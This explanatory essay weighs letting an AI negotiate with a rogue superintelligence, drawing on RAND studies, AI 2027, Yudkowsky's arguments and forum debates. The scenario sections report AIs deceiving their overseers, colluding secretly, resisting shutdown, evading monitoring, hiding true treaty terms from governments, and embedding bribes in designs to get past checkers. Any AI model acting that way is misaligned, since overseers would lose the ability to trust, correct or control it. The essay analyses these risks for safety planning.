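# Using one AI to negotiate with a rogue superintelligence

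## What is proposed, and for what emergency

A rogue superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people that pursues goals its makers did not intend and has escaped their control. The emergency begins after prevention has failed, when such an AI has copied itself across the world's computers or already holds real power over factories, weapons or money, and people must respond quickly. They can try to destroy it or cut it off. A small body of writing considers another option, in which a second AI negotiates a settlement with the first on humanity's behalf. Nobody has bargained with a superintelligence, so the arguments for and against this rest on game theory, invented scenarios and a few experiments with present models.

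The proposal makes more sense before an AI takeover than after one, when humanity would have very little to offer or to threaten. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2026) describes a takeover as AI systems controlling Earth as humans do today, with anyone who wanted to stop them as helpless as one person against the US military. He puts the chance of this at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he says the number isn't based on a quantitative model. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a UN scientific panel set a lower threshold in September 2026, defining loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Agents under test at OpenAI arguably crossed that threshold in July 2026, when they broke into the model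 repository Hugging Face, but they were not superintelligent.

### Who bargains, and with what

The set-up has three parties. The rogue AI is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers or users intended. It may threaten people simply because they are in its way, without hating them. The defending AI, which some writers call a counter-AI, acts for humanity. The humans it represents are the third party because they own most of what it would give away and have to live with the result. Supporters want an AI to negotiate because human diplomats might be too slow to follow the exchange and too easy to fool.

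Humanity could offer the rogue AI computing resources to run on, or a promise not to delete it. It could also offer a share of space. People make no use of other star systems today, so they would lose little now by giving some up, while an AI with very long plans might value them a great deal. In return, the rogue AI could stop spreading, leave the power grid alone, and perhaps hand back what it has seized. It could also offer information, such as where its copies are or how it escaped. The defending AI mostly contributes speed and understanding, but it also poses a threat to the rogue AI if it is strong enough to damage it.

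Information could also flow the other way. The journalist Andrew Revkin, writing about the philosopher Gray Cox's idea of a negotiated relationship with AI, suggests that an AI that thrives on information would value a living planet because evolution keeps generating data. When Revkin tried this idea on Google's chatbot Gemini, its replies included the objection that an AI might decide it no longer needed the biosphere once it had mapped enough of it. More generally, an offer is only worth something if the rogue AI wants what is offered and could not get it more easily by taking it.

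### The terms, in a lawsuit

A lawsuit illustrates some terms that negotiators and game theorists use for such situations. A customer sues a builder for $100,000. Both think she has a 60% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $15,000 in fees. If talks fail, she can expect 0.6 × $100,000 − $15,000 = $45,000. This is her fallback, what she gets without an agreement, which negotiators call the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). The builder's fallback is an expected loss of $60,000 + $15,000 = $75,000. Any payment between $45,000 and $75,000 is better for both than a trial, so these amounts form the bargaining range. The range is $30,000 wide, which equals the combined legal fees they save by settling.

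Now suppose the customer has found a witness the builder doesn't know about, and she puts her chances at 95%. Her fallback rises to $80,000, but the builder still won't pay more than $75,000, so they end up in court, even though a builder who knew about the witness would have paid $80,000. The witness is private information, meaning something one party knows and the other cannot check. The customer could tell the builder about the witness, but a customer who was bluffing could make the same claim.

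A settlement also needs credible commitment. A promise or a threat is credible if the other side has good reason to believe that whoever made it will carry it out. In the lawsuit this is easy because a court will enforce the contract, but no court could enforce one between humanity and a rogue superintelligence.

The rest of the translation is fairly direct. Each side's fallback is what it expects from fighting on, and if fighting would harm both, a bargaining range might exist. Unlike people, the rogue AI knows how many copies of itself exist and where they are. The defending AI is in the lawyer's position because it understands the conflict better than the people it represents, and they have to trust it.

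### What officials have studied instead

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes between restricting what a rogue AI is able to do and changing its incentives, for instance by making good behaviour more attractive to the AI. Negotiation is a way of changing incentives. Public planning for the emergency has focused almost entirely on restriction.

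The most direct treatment is Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), from RAND, an American public policy and security research organisation. Vermeer assumes an AI that has spread across the globe, or soon will, and that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice, and examines three options. He has serious doubts about all of them.

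The most drastic option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which the US would create by detonating nuclear warheads in space to damage electronics on the ground. At the benchmark peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse induces 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could permanently damage small components. But buildings weaken the pulse (metal siding without windows cuts the field tenfold), and one detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, staggered to let the atmosphere recover. The plan would work only if the weapons were available, the pulse damaged enough hardware, the AI was harmed more than humanity, and other nuclear powers did not mistake the detonations for a first strike. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions hold, and concludes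 that the pulse may not be a viable option.

Shutting down the internet looks somewhat better, but only as a way to contain the AI. One method would use the border gateway protocol, which directs traffic between networks, but the US would need control of nearly all the big backbone providers, most of which are probably abroad. Vermeer finds it more tractable to use the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve operators of its root servers are headquartered in the US and the other three in allied countries. However, a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. He regards physically unplugging the network as infeasible because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables, plus satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would leave the AI running, and people would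 have to organise the hunt for it without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to use AI tools. He sketches "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a hunter-killer AI that would track it from system to system and erase it. He considers these more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. The hunter-killer would have to be strong enough to beat an unconstrained opponent while staying under human control, and he acknowledges that these requirements may be incompatible. But it could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power.

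A hunter-killer AI is a defending AI with a different assignment, so the worry about controlling it also applies to an AI that negotiates. Vermeer's three verdicts also give a rough estimate of what humanity could fall back on without a deal, and those options are poor. People therefore have a reason to want a deal, but the rogue AI has a reason to offer little, at least if it knows how weak their options are.

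Vermeer does not evaluate negotiation. He leaves methods to "deter, coerce, or persuade rogue AI" outside the scope of his paper, but calls them likely critical elements of an overall strategy. The omission is therefore not a judgment against bargaining.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question. It reports four runs of a two-hour RAND crisis game in which about fifty analysts and current and former officials played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who did it. A week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and their motives are unknown. In every run the players wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas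 ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also asked for a back channel to Beijing, rather than to the agents.

The game's designers scripted its agents never to communicate. Players said they would need to better understand a rogue AI's motives and psychology to communicate with it, and Smith and colleagues list this among the key issues. None of the capabilities and playbooks the players later requested is a plan to negotiate, but this is weak evidence about what officials would do, because the players had nobody to bargain with.

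Three months earlier, also at RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined preparedness more broadly in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Their main recommendations cover detection, escalation and containment, but not bargaining. They found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk, which is roughly the situation in which others propose to negotiate.

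### How far the proposal has got

Newer official guidance has the same scope. In October 2026 three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published ten practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of "superintelligence". The agencies now use that word in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order, so the practices apply to present-day AI agents. According to a Russian news report, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), the agencies advise organisations to isolate affected systems, revoke credentials, restore the compromised environment, find the root cause and notify the authorities. The agencies drew the practices from existing security methods.

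AI companies are also preparing for a catastrophic AI event, at least politically. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), relaying Axios's reporting, senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are rehearsing for a backlash from the public and Washington after such an event, most likely a large cyberattack.

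As of December 2026, no government or company appears to have published a plan to negotiate with a rogue AI, though unpublished plans may exist. The public material consists of forum essays, some game theory, and scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which AIs make a deal of roughly this kind. Nobody has worked out who would authorise the defending AI, what it could concede, or how a government would ratify the result in the time available.

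People who take the idea seriously disagree about most of it. Supporters would let an AI loyal to humanity negotiate a settlement with the rogue one, because they think only a comparable mind could negotiate well or check the other side's promises. Sceptics answer that the two AIs might gain more from a deal with each other than from one that includes people. A stranger proposal is for humanity to bargain through an AI that does not yet exist. The rogue AI would show restraint now in the hope that a later, friendlier AI will reward it. Others would rather make deals much earlier, with AIs still weak enough to need what people can offer.

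## The case for letting an AI negotiate for humanity

The most obvious reason to send an AI is speed. Forecasters can only guess how fast a superintelligence would think. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in April 2025, the first American superintelligence runs as almost a million copies, each working around the clock at 40 times human speed. If a cabinet spent an hour discussing an offer from such an AI, the AI would have the equivalent of a 40-hour working week to prepare its next move or copy itself somewhere safer. An AI negotiator of similar speed would not give it that time.

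An AI negotiator would only speed up the talking, though. People would still have to approve the result, and terms that require physical work, such as replacing chips, could take months to carry out. So speed matters most when offers expire quickly. A government could save time by deciding in advance what its AI may concede, but it wouldn't yet know what the opponent wanted.

Besides being fast, a negotiator has to be able to tell a good offer from a trap. Suppose the rogue AI hands over a list of all its copies, with a proof that the list is complete. Human experts might need months to check the proof, or might never manage it. *AI 2027* describes a milder version of this problem. Researchers suspect a model, Agent-4, of hiding its results, so they question isolated copies of it. The copies all claim that the techniques are too complicated for humans and give explanations that nobody can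 decipher. The researchers catch them because the copies contradict each other on follow-up questions, and weaker AIs help by searching old messages for lies. But a rogue AI at large would not let people question its copies separately, and a superintelligence might give consistent answers anyway. People would then need an AI that can follow the argument, and they would have to trust its findings or ask another AI.

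An AI might also examine its opponent more closely than any diplomat could. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a defending AI might understand a rogue AI's weights well enough to predict whether it will keep a promise. This requires access to the weights, which the rogue AI has a motive to grant if honesty would get it better terms. However, the defending AI could also use them to look for weaknesses.

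A defending AI would improve humanity's position even if it never communicated with the rogue AI, because people would have a better chance in a fight. In the lawsuit, if the customer hires a better lawyer and her chances rise from 60% to 70%, both ends of the bargaining range go up by $10,000 before anyone makes an offer. Similarly, a rogue AI that expects to do worse in a fight should accept less in a settlement. However, the rogue AI would have to know how strong the defending AI is, and it might attack before the defending AI is ready.

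A deal might also require little from humanity. A rogue AI that only wants to keep running, or to work on some class of puzzles, might settle for a few data centres. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists preferences that people can satisfy "reasonably cheaply" among the conditions that make a deal with a misaligned AI useful. According to Redwood, the AI's wants don't need to have a limit, and it matters more that the AI doesn't want people to do things they find deeply abhorrent. But Redwood is discussing weaker AIs. Another of its conditions is that the AI doesn't have a high probability of taking over, and a rogue superintelligence may well fail to meet it.

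Some AIs might also give something up for certainty. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI cares much more about reliability than speed, because by starting to colonise space a few years late it would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach. An AI like that has a reason to avoid a risky fight, but the one in the story is also patient enough to deceive people until it can't lose.

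Two of these reasons don't depend on who negotiates. A strong defending AI would improve humanity's position if talks failed, even if a human diplomat negotiated, and any negotiator could satisfy a rogue AI whose wants took few resources to meet. The argument for using an AI negotiator therefore rests on speed, comprehension and inspection, and an AI that only advised human negotiators could provide much of the comprehension and inspection.

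### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* also has the fullest worked example of such a negotiation. The deal comes in the "slowdown" ending, one of the story's two. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds signs that its AI, Agent-4, has been lying, and the committee that oversees the project votes 6–4 to slow down. The company later shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a model that reasons in English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but its overseers can read its reasoning, so they try one training method after another and compare that reasoning with the goals they intended. The result is Safer-2, which is aligned. Humans can no longer read the reasoning of the next model, Safer-3, but Safer-2 can. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, the superintelligence that arrives in April 2028.

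The Chinese company DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same flaw as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It adopts an alignment method that looks good to everyone present, and ends up with a misaligned superintelligence, DeepCent-2. OpenBrain also has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, because the US government has merged the leading American projects. In February 2028, OpenBrain's AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 200 and DeepCent's by a factor of 150, while American cyberattacks slow Chinese progress by 40%.

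Human diplomacy has made no progress by this point. In December 2027 the diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. They do nothing, because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither believes the technology can guarantee the other's honesty. Two months later Safer-3 sets out the president's options, including a deal with China, and he chooses to race. At a summit in June, some American delegates wear earpieces to hear Safer-4's advice, and the Chinese delegates carry laptops connected to DeepCent-2.

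The Americans say they could prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if they had its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. Safer-4 then designs tests for the Chinese to run in their own data centres. DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans suspect that it has been in charge of security there and may have sabotaged the tests. Inspecting the other AI is supposed to be one of an AI negotiator's main advantages, but here its owners won't allow it.

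In July DeepCent-2 makes Safer-4 an offer without its government's knowledge. It admits that it is completely misaligned, perhaps through euphemisms in its public writing that Safer-4 understands but no human could confirm. It wants to keep accumulating power, computing resources and certain kinds of information forever, and it regards the Chinese population as an annoyance. Safer-4 replies that it is loyal to its American masters, who will eventually want to colonize the universe. The two AIs therefore compete for space, but only Safer-4 cares much about Earth.

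The American side is stronger, so Safer-4 gets the property rights to most of the resources in space. DeepCent-2 gets the rest, which the short summary of *AI 2027* places in the depths of space. In return, it lets Safer-4 do more or less what it likes on Earth. If Safer-4 wants to overthrow the Chinese government and install an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will agree to that too, for an extra few percent. The AIs settle the exact shares more by calculation than by haggling. DeepCent-2 wants unlimited resources, and it is easy to satisfy only because most of what it wants is where nobody lives.

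Because neither AI trusts the other, they agree to design a third AI together, Consensus-1, whose overriding priority is to enforce the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it later receives. They also design hardware that can run only Consensus-1. America and China then replace their old chips at the same pace, while international monitors check both countries.

If the Americans broke the deal when 30% of their infrastructure had switched to Consensus-1, they would have to fight that 30% as well as everything China has. Either country could hide a few data centres, but its own infrastructure would be bound to track them down. Once a large majority of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country would have to defeat its own infrastructure before it could attack the other. This protection is presumably weakest at the start, and the whole replacement takes several months, so the two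 sides can begin with their most important chips.

Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy, a peace treaty that gives both countries practically everything they want. The machinery that enforces the decoy also secretly enforces the real agreement. American officials could warn the Chinese and offer to take a lie-detector test to prove it, but Beijing wouldn't trust an American detector, and DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one.

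The public in both countries celebrates the treaty, which later helps to bring down the Chinese leadership that signed it. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections.

Safer-4 answers to a committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, so it does not exactly represent humanity either. In this story, the committee uses its power in ways that are largely good for the world. But even if an AI negotiates well, the deal is only as fair as the AI's instructions, and nobody outside the committee has any say in those.

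### What the deal depends on

The negotiation depends on Safer-4 being loyal, and the people who rely on it can't be sure that it is. Its test results look reassuring, but AIs wrote most of the tests, and if Safer-4 is misaligned, its makers will find out too late. In the story's other ending, the American AI is misaligned. It and its Chinese counterpart also propose a treaty that includes a Consensus-1 and a ceremonial replacement of chips, but that treaty is a compromise between the two AIs, and nearly everyone ends up dead. People welcome both treaties warmly, and outside observers would have a hard time telling them apart.

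Safer-4 also has to be the stronger party. The calculation that gives it most of space would presumably have given it a small share if DeepCent-2 had held the fivefold advantage. America has that advantage because of decisions it made well before the negotiation, and a government that hadn't made them could hardly catch up once an emergency had begun.

The rogue AI must be contained enough to have a reason to negotiate, and this is where the story differs most from the emergency Vermeer describes. DeepCent-2 runs mostly in known data centres and still depends on a government for chips and power. That government can sign a treaty and replace the hardware. An AI that had spread across stolen computers worldwide would have no such government behind it, and nobody could replace its chips on schedule because nobody would know where they all were. DeepCent-2 also makes the first approach, before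 any war has started, whereas a rogue AI that was already winning would have less reason to negotiate.

Finally, the treaty has to be enforceable. An appendix to *AI 2027* concedes that nobody can design an AI like Consensus-1 today, but predicts that it will be easy once people have solved the problem of aligning superintelligences. It argues that if developers can align an AI to a set of instructions, they can align it to a treaty. That seems right, but it means that enforcement depends on the same unsolved problem as Safer-4's loyalty. If that problem stays unsolved, humanity will have neither a negotiator it can trust nor a reliable way to enforce the treaty.

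*AI 2027* is a forecasting exercise and gives no evidence that such a deal would work. It calls its slowdown ending a best guess at how humanity might muddle through with some luck, says that the ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, and doesn't recommend it as a plan. It also describes its pace of AI progress in 2027 as roughly a median guess and says that progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. The story is useful mainly because it specifies what the deal would require giving up, how it would work and who it would harm, which lets readers see where such a deal would fail. But Safer-4 is loyal because the story was written that way, so its good behaviour is not evidence of how a real AI would act.

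### What the same team recommends

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike the team's earlier scenario, this one is a recommendation. Axios' *First look* quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings.

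Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and a little of the new plan, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that the other side can audit. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that each country hides the remaining 1.5% and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the deal provides a limited amount of time.

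In the mid-2030s both countries pause AI development once their AIs are about as capable as the best human minds, and have them work on alignment for some years. Safety during the pause depends mainly on confining the AIs, because they may not be fully loyal. They run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that smuggling out an AI's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

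If an AI escapes anyway, or makes progress towards escaping, the plan is to be ready to trade with it rather than treat it as a pure enemy. Alexander gives no terms for such a trade. He also says that none of the plan's safeguards would control a true superintelligence, which is why the plan delays building one. At a later stage, countries, companies or individuals give their own values to aligned AIs, which settle any conflicts by bargaining among themselves in ways that people can't follow. These AIs would be negotiating for humans, but only after researchers had learned to align them, and not with a rogue AI.

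The plan would be politically difficult to carry out. Alexander acknowledges that America makes only good decisions in the scenario, while other countries behave as they realistically would. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would accept the plan's premise that AI policy and China policy are inseparable.

In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, another reader objected that controlling the big data centres wouldn't be enough if somebody discovered an algorithm that could make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reply was that the plan also includes significant efforts to slow down progress in algorithms. One of the team added that Plan S, a much stricter alternative, might be better than Plan A. If either plan failed, people would face a rogue superintelligence with whatever defending AI they had by then, so the recommendation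 reduces the need for a negotiator but doesn't remove it.

### AIs that keep each other in check

Plan A uses AIs from rival companies and countries as guards for a limited period. Others propose a permanent balance among many AIs. The Foresight Institute's book chapter *Welcome New Players* argues for an alternative to a single all-powerful AI with the right values. People may be unable to avoid creating non-human entities with all sorts of goals, and judging those goals precisely is so hard that the technology might arrive before anyone knows how to do it. The chapter describes civilisation itself as a superintelligence, already aligned with human interests, that combines the intelligence of many participants. On this view, an AI with unfamiliar goals is a new participant to accommodate, and bargaining with it would be an ordinary part of life rather than an emergency measure.

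This has one clear advantage over relying on a Safer-4, because people would not have to stake everything on one AI's loyalty. If a negotiator sold them out, other AIs might notice and have their own reasons to object. However, the balance holds only while no AI becomes more powerful than the rest combined, and a rogue superintelligence might do that. *AI 2027* also shows a limit to what a balance can do for people. In both endings, the American and Chinese AIs are strong enough that fighting would harm both, and they come to terms. AIs that are evenly enough matched have a reason to bargain with each other, but their deal will include people only if one of the AIs wants it to or if people still have something the AIs need.

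## The case that the two AIs would settle without humanity

Two AIs of similar strength may well make a deal, but people need a reason to think that the deal would include humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it would not. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and items 34 and 35 concern schemes that rely on several AIs. Both items apply to emergency talks with a rogue AI, though he wasn't writing about such talks.

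In item 34 he argues that people can't take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences, for instance because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity, and writes that the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is for the twenty to cooperate with each other and not with people. An equilibrium is an outcome that no party can improve for itself by changing only its own behaviour. He doesn't derive this one from a model, and situations with so many parties usually have more than one equilibrium, so calling it obvious isn't enough to support the claim.

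*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post that opposes playing AIs off against each other, explains why the plan is tempting. AIs whose goals conflict with humanity's probably have goals that conflict with each other's too, so people could put them in situations where each gains by betraying the rest. In item 35 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky argues that this stops working once the AIs can reason about each other's code. He thinks any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave like a single agent.

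In his example, one AI designs molecule-sized machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. Another AI checks the designs for its human owners and secretly wants to fill the universe with paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any AI that lets its designs through. A checker clever enough to verify this commitment then has a reason to approve the designs. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, and the checker can see that this new AI would divide the universe between them. In both versions, the human reviewers see only that the design passed inspection.

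A defending AI would be in the checker's position. If people asked it to check the rogue AI's proof that it had listed all its copies, the proof could contain a bribe that only the defending AI would recognise. People would be relying on the defending AI to report the bribe rather than accept it.

### The argument in steps

Applied to one rogue AI and one defending AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

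1. Both AIs would gain by avoiding a fight.
2. Each AI can check the other's promises better than people can check the promises of either.
3. People add little to the bargain, so neither AI has a reason to give them a share.
4. The AIs therefore settle with each other and divide the world between them.

The first premise is plausible if the AIs are close enough in strength for each to fear losing. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares aren't sure they would be. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building a superintelligence with present methods would be fatal. A page in its online supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, addresses the hope that AIs will want property rights among themselves and so have a use for law. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that one AI makes a breakthrough, outruns its competitors and controls the world, so that it needs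 no deal with anyone. If there are several AIs, they might build a single successor that represents their combined goals, or find a way to fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. People have no role in any of these outcomes.

The second premise is harder to assess. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post responding to Yudkowsky, describes the ideal case. The AIs read each other's code, negotiate terms that give each as much control over the future as it could otherwise expect, and adopt a shared utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that reflects the agreement. According to the post, this probably won't work so neatly, because an AI's values may not take the form of an explicit utility function, and the other AIs may be unsure whether it is deceiving them about its code. But the premise only requires the AIs to be better at checking than people, and they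 could be much better and still make mistakes.

The third premise depends on how much the AIs need people. Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of everything, and each AI has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 0.5 × 80% = 40% from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40%. Two selfish AIs would give no share to people who contributed nothing. Now suppose people control power stations and factories that would raise the defending AI's chance of winning to 60%. Its expected share from fighting rises to 0.6 × 80% = 48%, so even a selfish defending AI would give people up to 8% of everything for their help.

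However, it would want to give something in return only for as long as it needed the help. When Britain made peace with the United States in 1783, it no longer needed its Native American allies to fight. It gave up land where they lived, and the treaty didn't mention them.

If the defending AI truly wants what humans want, premise 3 fails. People may still add little to the bargain, but the defending AI wants them to have a share. In the example, it would use its 40% or more for their benefit even if they contributed nothing. The first two premises and Yudkowsky's claim that people can't take part in the agreement can all still be true. Similarly, a small child can't take part in settling a lawsuit but can benefit from the settlement if a good guardian handles the claim.

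Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a strong objection to sending an AI that merely has different goals from the rogue AI and relying on their rivalry, but not to sending a loyal one. People would have to know which kind they had, though. In item 31 of the same list, Yudkowsky says that an AI aware of its strategic situation can choose what it shows people in order to deceive them, so they can't establish its loyalty by watching its behavior. The engineer Eric Drexler disputes that capable AIs would collude so readily, but people would have little chance to test this once an emergency had begun.

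### A story with both kinds of settlement

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project tells a story in which misaligned AIs make a deal with each other and later another with an aligned AI. The story starts from *AI 2027* but changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down.

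In the autumn of 2027, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to catch it soon, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights. DeepCent gives the copy to its own model, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, starts a few copies of Agent-4, gets around DeepCent's monitoring and talks to them.

Without an ally, each AI would probably end up powerless compared with the United States. But each would betray the other as soon as it could seize power alone. The AIs solve this with something like a corporate merger, forming a joint entity from hundreds of thousands of copies of both, spread throughout DeepCent's research operation. Neither can take power without the other, so neither gains by defecting. DeepCent's staff know they are using Agent-4, but not that the two AIs have become allies.

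This is roughly the outcome Yudkowsky predicts, but the AIs reach it by arranging to keep needing each other, not by proving anything about their code. If this worked in reality, two AIs could collude long before they could verify each other's promises, at least while neither was strong enough to act alone.

The second settlement comes in December. The American government has ordered Agent-4's shutdown, but Agent-4 has spread copies of itself across the internet, and more than a dozen countries have started using it. Deep-1 has become the stronger Deep-2, which controls a large part of China's military technology. Even so, the two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they expect to fall behind because the United States has far more computing power. They try to turn the world's governments against each other. When an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data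 centre fails to start a wider war, they decide to negotiate.

Deep-2 and Agent-4 approach Elara-3, an aligned AI that the United States now relies on, over an unmonitored channel. They tell it that they have built up conventional and biological weapons and are willing to use them, but that a settlement would be better for everyone. They care little about Earth and offer to leave it to Elara-3 in return for a share of the rest of the universe. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space and Agent-4 will get 25%. Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

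The American side would probably have won a war, so this settlement is a poor result for it. Elara-3 accepts because a war would kill a great many people, which doesn't trouble the other two AIs. It is also as cautious as the people it represents, and would rather have a smaller share for certain than risk losing everything. Two AIs with a one-in-ten chance of taking over therefore get three-quarters of space. Because Elara-3 is loyal to people, they get a share in the settlement, but the other side can also threaten them to get better terms.

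Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which decides to go ahead. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about a public arms-control treaty. The AIs design a Consensus-1 to enforce both agreements, as in *AI 2027*, but its chips take most of a year to make. For the first few months, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Over the following decades, Elara-3's side overthrows the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which realise too late that their AIs have betrayed them. Those governments suffer something close to what Yudkowsky expects for humanity, while the side with a loyal AI keeps Earth and a quarter of space.

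The story can't show how likely any of this is. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on it for the AI Futures Project, finds the shift from upheaval to a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He still takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the crisis games the team runs. The scenario's main author thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and he wrote the version where it holds, largely because that was easier to model. He also tried endings without a Consensus-1, or with one that served many nations, and ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether those problems reflect something about the world or a lack of imagination.

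### Could people outbid the other AI?

Perhaps people don't have to wait for the AIs to include them and could make their own offer to the rogue AI, or to one of several. The best discussion of this idea grew out of Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that people could defend themselves much better than *AI 2027* suggests, for instance by having AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them.

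Kokotajlo reposted the essay with his comments on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He replied that in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, people never learn to make an AI loyal to anyone, and nearly all new technology comes from the leading American and Chinese AIs. If those two make a deal, they can cut out everyone else. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who has written about making deals with AIs, added that several misaligned superintelligences would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils.

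A commenter called GideonF was less sure. One misaligned AI might do better by siding with people, who could offer it 80% of the reachable universe for using their resources to defeat the others. That is more than double the third it would get by splitting everything equally with two other AIs.

The other AIs could make counter-offers, however. Suppose there are just two AIs and humanity, and any two of them could defeat the third. The AIs agree to take half each. People then offer the first AI 80%, so the second, which now faces getting nothing, offers it 90%. People can respond by offering the second AI 50%, which is much better than the 10% it would have kept. This can go on forever, because under any division, two of the parties could both do better by leaving out the third. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core. The bidding ends when two parties can bind themselves to a deal,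 so even if people are strong enough to decide which AI wins, they also need to make promises that an AI will believe.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson thought people were probably better placed than a misaligned AI, even a superintelligent one, to make deals with another AI, though he said he could easily change his mind. He argued that people can promise resources through legal institutions they are committed to upholding. A misaligned AI can't do that, and another AI has less reason to trust it because it plans to break the law and lie its way to power. Davidson compared this to revolutions, in which the winners often turn on each other after undermining the rule of law. He added that a single AI could switch sides and inform on all the others.

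*Superintelligence and Law* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, gives Davidson some support. It predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with people and with other AIs. But it considers a future in which AIs write, interpret and administer the law. If AIs ran the courts, people could hardly claim the courts as an advantage. A court's protection also matters only to an AI that expects the court to survive, and a rogue AI that thinks it is winning has no reason to expect that. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest well before an emergency.

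Finnveden was in favour of offering deals but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that were far smarter than people, widely deployed and wanted a lot of resources. One reason was that he doubted people would offer enough. He put the chance that they would make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources below 50%, even if it would prevent a takeover. Such an offer would also give up much of what they were trying to save. Davidson replied that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement, and that a small offer might be enough if the AI had diminishing returns to resources, meaning that each extra unit was worth less to it than the last. Finnveden agreed that an AI like that might be satisfied with a big Bitcoin wallet. But he thought a few individuals would struggle to give an AI legal rights that other people wouldn't take away, or weapons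 with which it could punish a broken promise.

Finnveden also thought the AIs would try to make sure each of them kept some bargaining power after the takeover, much as Agent-4 and Deep-1 do by merging, rather than rely on each other's promises. Davidson answered that people could try the same thing with an AI, but conceded that AIs would probably be more willing to set it up.

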